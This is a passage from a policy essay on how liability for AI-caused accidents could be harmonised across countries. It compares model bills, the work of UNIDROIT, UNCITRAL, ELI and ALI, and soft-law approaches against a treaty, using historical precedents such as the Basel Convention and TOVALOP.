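- The product bill mostly uses each state's existing tests for a defect, so two countries could copy it word for word and still reach different results. An international version would need its own test.
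- Both bills can apply wherever the model is available. If forty countries enacted them, all forty could claim to govern the same accident, so the text would have to decide which law takes priority.
- The catastrophe bill borrows its definition of critical infrastructure from an American statute. An international version would need a common definition, and should count deaths across borders, so that 60 in D and 60 in E clearly pass the threshold of 100.

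No legislature appears to have taken up either bill. Some lawmakers are working on similar ideas, apparently independently. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, for example, describes a state bill that would make chatbot providers strictly liable.

American states copy one another's AI laws, but mostly on subjects other than liability. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included liability for developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that three later state bills dropped such provisions and concentrated on transparency. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus between American states and other countries on safety frameworks. Rules can therefore spread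 without a treaty, but liability rules may spread less easily, because paying for the damage from a blackout would cost a developer far more than publishing a safety framework.

### What the law-reform bodies have begun

The closest thing to an international project on AI liability is at UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body in Rome that drafts private law texts and counts the United States and China among its members. Germany's justice ministry proposed work on civil liability for digital risks, including AI, and UNIDROIT's General Assembly approved it in December 2025. According to UNIDROIT's *Projects to be initiated under the 2026-2028 Work Programme* (2026), experts will first work out how legislators should analyse these risks, and will draft liability principles only if the governing council later agrees.

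By May 2026, UNIDROIT's staff had drafted a note classifying digital risks and hoped to hold a workshop in the third quarter. The project has medium priority, behind work on farm finance and insolvent insurers. Even if it succeeds, it will produce guidance for legislators, not a treaty.

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, has done more on AI but almost nothing on accidents. Its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting covers contracts that automated systems make. UNCITRAL's *Work programme of the Commission* (2026) lists no project on AI liability. ICLRC, a Russian research centre, observed the commission's summer 2026 session. According to its *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), the commission told its staff to help the European Law Institute (ELI) and others write model contract terms for automated dealings.

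The European Law Institute's *Draft Minutes of the ELI Council Meeting* (2026) record that the contract terms should address unexpected results and who is responsible for an AI assistant's actions. Such terms might settle a dispute between the developer and the deployer, but the factory owner has no contract with either.

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body of European lawyers, has also worked on liability to injured people, publishing a draft product liability directive in 2022. The EU did not adopt one of the draft's main ideas, a common rule of liability for companies that break EU product safety law. In June 2026, ELI's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* suggested how courts should treat chatbots under the directive that the EU did pass. It tentatively proposed distinguishing between companies that give customers software as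 a tool, which makes the software a product, and companies that use software themselves to provide a service. Even if the agent in C counted as a service, software running behind it could still be a defective product. These are only suggestions, and the EU's top court will ultimately decide how the directive applies.

The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the principles will focus on injury and property damage and can guide courts where no legislation applies. They could therefore help the factory owner but probably not the shopkeeper. Advisers discussed a second preliminary draft in June 2026.

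The two professors leading the ALI project, Mark Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan, have both questioned broad strict liability. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for developers, while Geistfeld argues that strict liability would make compensation through insurance much more expensive. The ALI's principles could therefore differ considerably from the catastrophe bill, which would give legislatures rival models to copy. Illinois's SB 3444 would have moved even further from strict liability, freeing many developers from liability at roughly the level of harm that triggers strict liability under the catastrophe bill.

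### Soft law and a treaty compared

| Test | Soft law | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Experts can publish without waiting for ratification, but each legislature or court must then adopt the text | Takes effect only after enough states ratify, which took almost six years for the first oil convention |
| Ease of amendment | Drafters can revise the text at any time, but countries that enacted the old version keep it until they change their laws | Usually needs new ratifications, unless the treaty allows automatic updates |
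| Uniformity | Each country can change whatever it dislikes | Members share the main rules, apart from permitted exceptions |
| Enforcement of judgments | Each country decides whether to enforce foreign judgments and can change its mind | Members must enforce one another's judgments |
| Access to a common fund | Only if companies or governments separately agree to create one | The treaty can create one and require contributions |
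| Hold over unwilling states | None | None over states that never join |

Soft law can be slow to produce. The ALI took seven years to approve a text on remedies for injury, according to *ALI approves the "Restatement of the Law Third, Torts"* (2026). That text is a Restatement, which mainly organises existing case law, whereas principles can be more forward-looking. Courts may also ignore the result. According to Hyperdimensional, the ALI's 1998 Restatement on product liability often has almost the force of a statute, but the European Law Institute finds that American states still have not widely accepted it.

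Soft law can supply much of a convention's legal content. A model law can define a frontier developer, name the liable party, impose strict liability, require insurance and specify when courts should presume a defect. If D enacted all this, the factory owner would have a much better claim in D's courts.

A model law can also help more with enforcement than a reader might infer from the table. Most American states' statutes on foreign judgments follow one, and A could adopt something similar for AI claims. But A's parliament could reverse that choice after the first expensive judgment, and D would have no right to object.

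A shared fund is harder to create through model laws. D and E could each copy a law creating a national fund, but neither would have a claim on the other's money or on A's taxpayers. If each fund could charge only for sales in its own country, D and E would collect very little because they are small. An industry agreement could raise more, but only from developers willing to sign it.

### Would soft law lead to a treaty or replace one?

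Supporters can point to cases where a non-binding text made a later treaty easier to negotiate, since negotiators who already share definitions have less to argue about. The UN's environment programme approved guidelines on hazardous waste in 1987, and states adopted the Basel Convention two years later. After Chernobyl, states agreed on two emergency treaties quickly, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written guidelines on the same subjects.

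In both cases, though, progress on liability was much slower. The guidelines had helped states agree on notification and safe handling, which cost much less than compensating victims.

The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss are a more direct warning about relying on non-binding principles. The UN General Assembly commended them to governments but has repeatedly put off deciding whether to turn them into a treaty. Without a treaty, a government that doesn't want to pay can endorse the principles without acting on them.

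TOVALOP gives some support to both sides. It showed that tanker owners could afford to compensate victims, and it didn't stop the treaties from spreading. But it also gave countries that had not ratified them another source of money, so they had less reason to hurry.

For AI, replacement seems the greater danger if the first good laws protect only people in large markets. Once American and European victims can sue successfully at home, their governments will have less reason to negotiate for people in D and E. The two small states should still support UNIDROIT's project, because it could produce the definitions and rules of proof that a treaty would need. They should also ask now for a draft clause on mutual enforcement, before governments decide the principles are enough.

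An industry agreement could carry less of this risk if it expired in each country on a fixed date or when a treaty took effect there, whichever came first. Victims would have some protection in the meantime, and their governments would know it was temporary.
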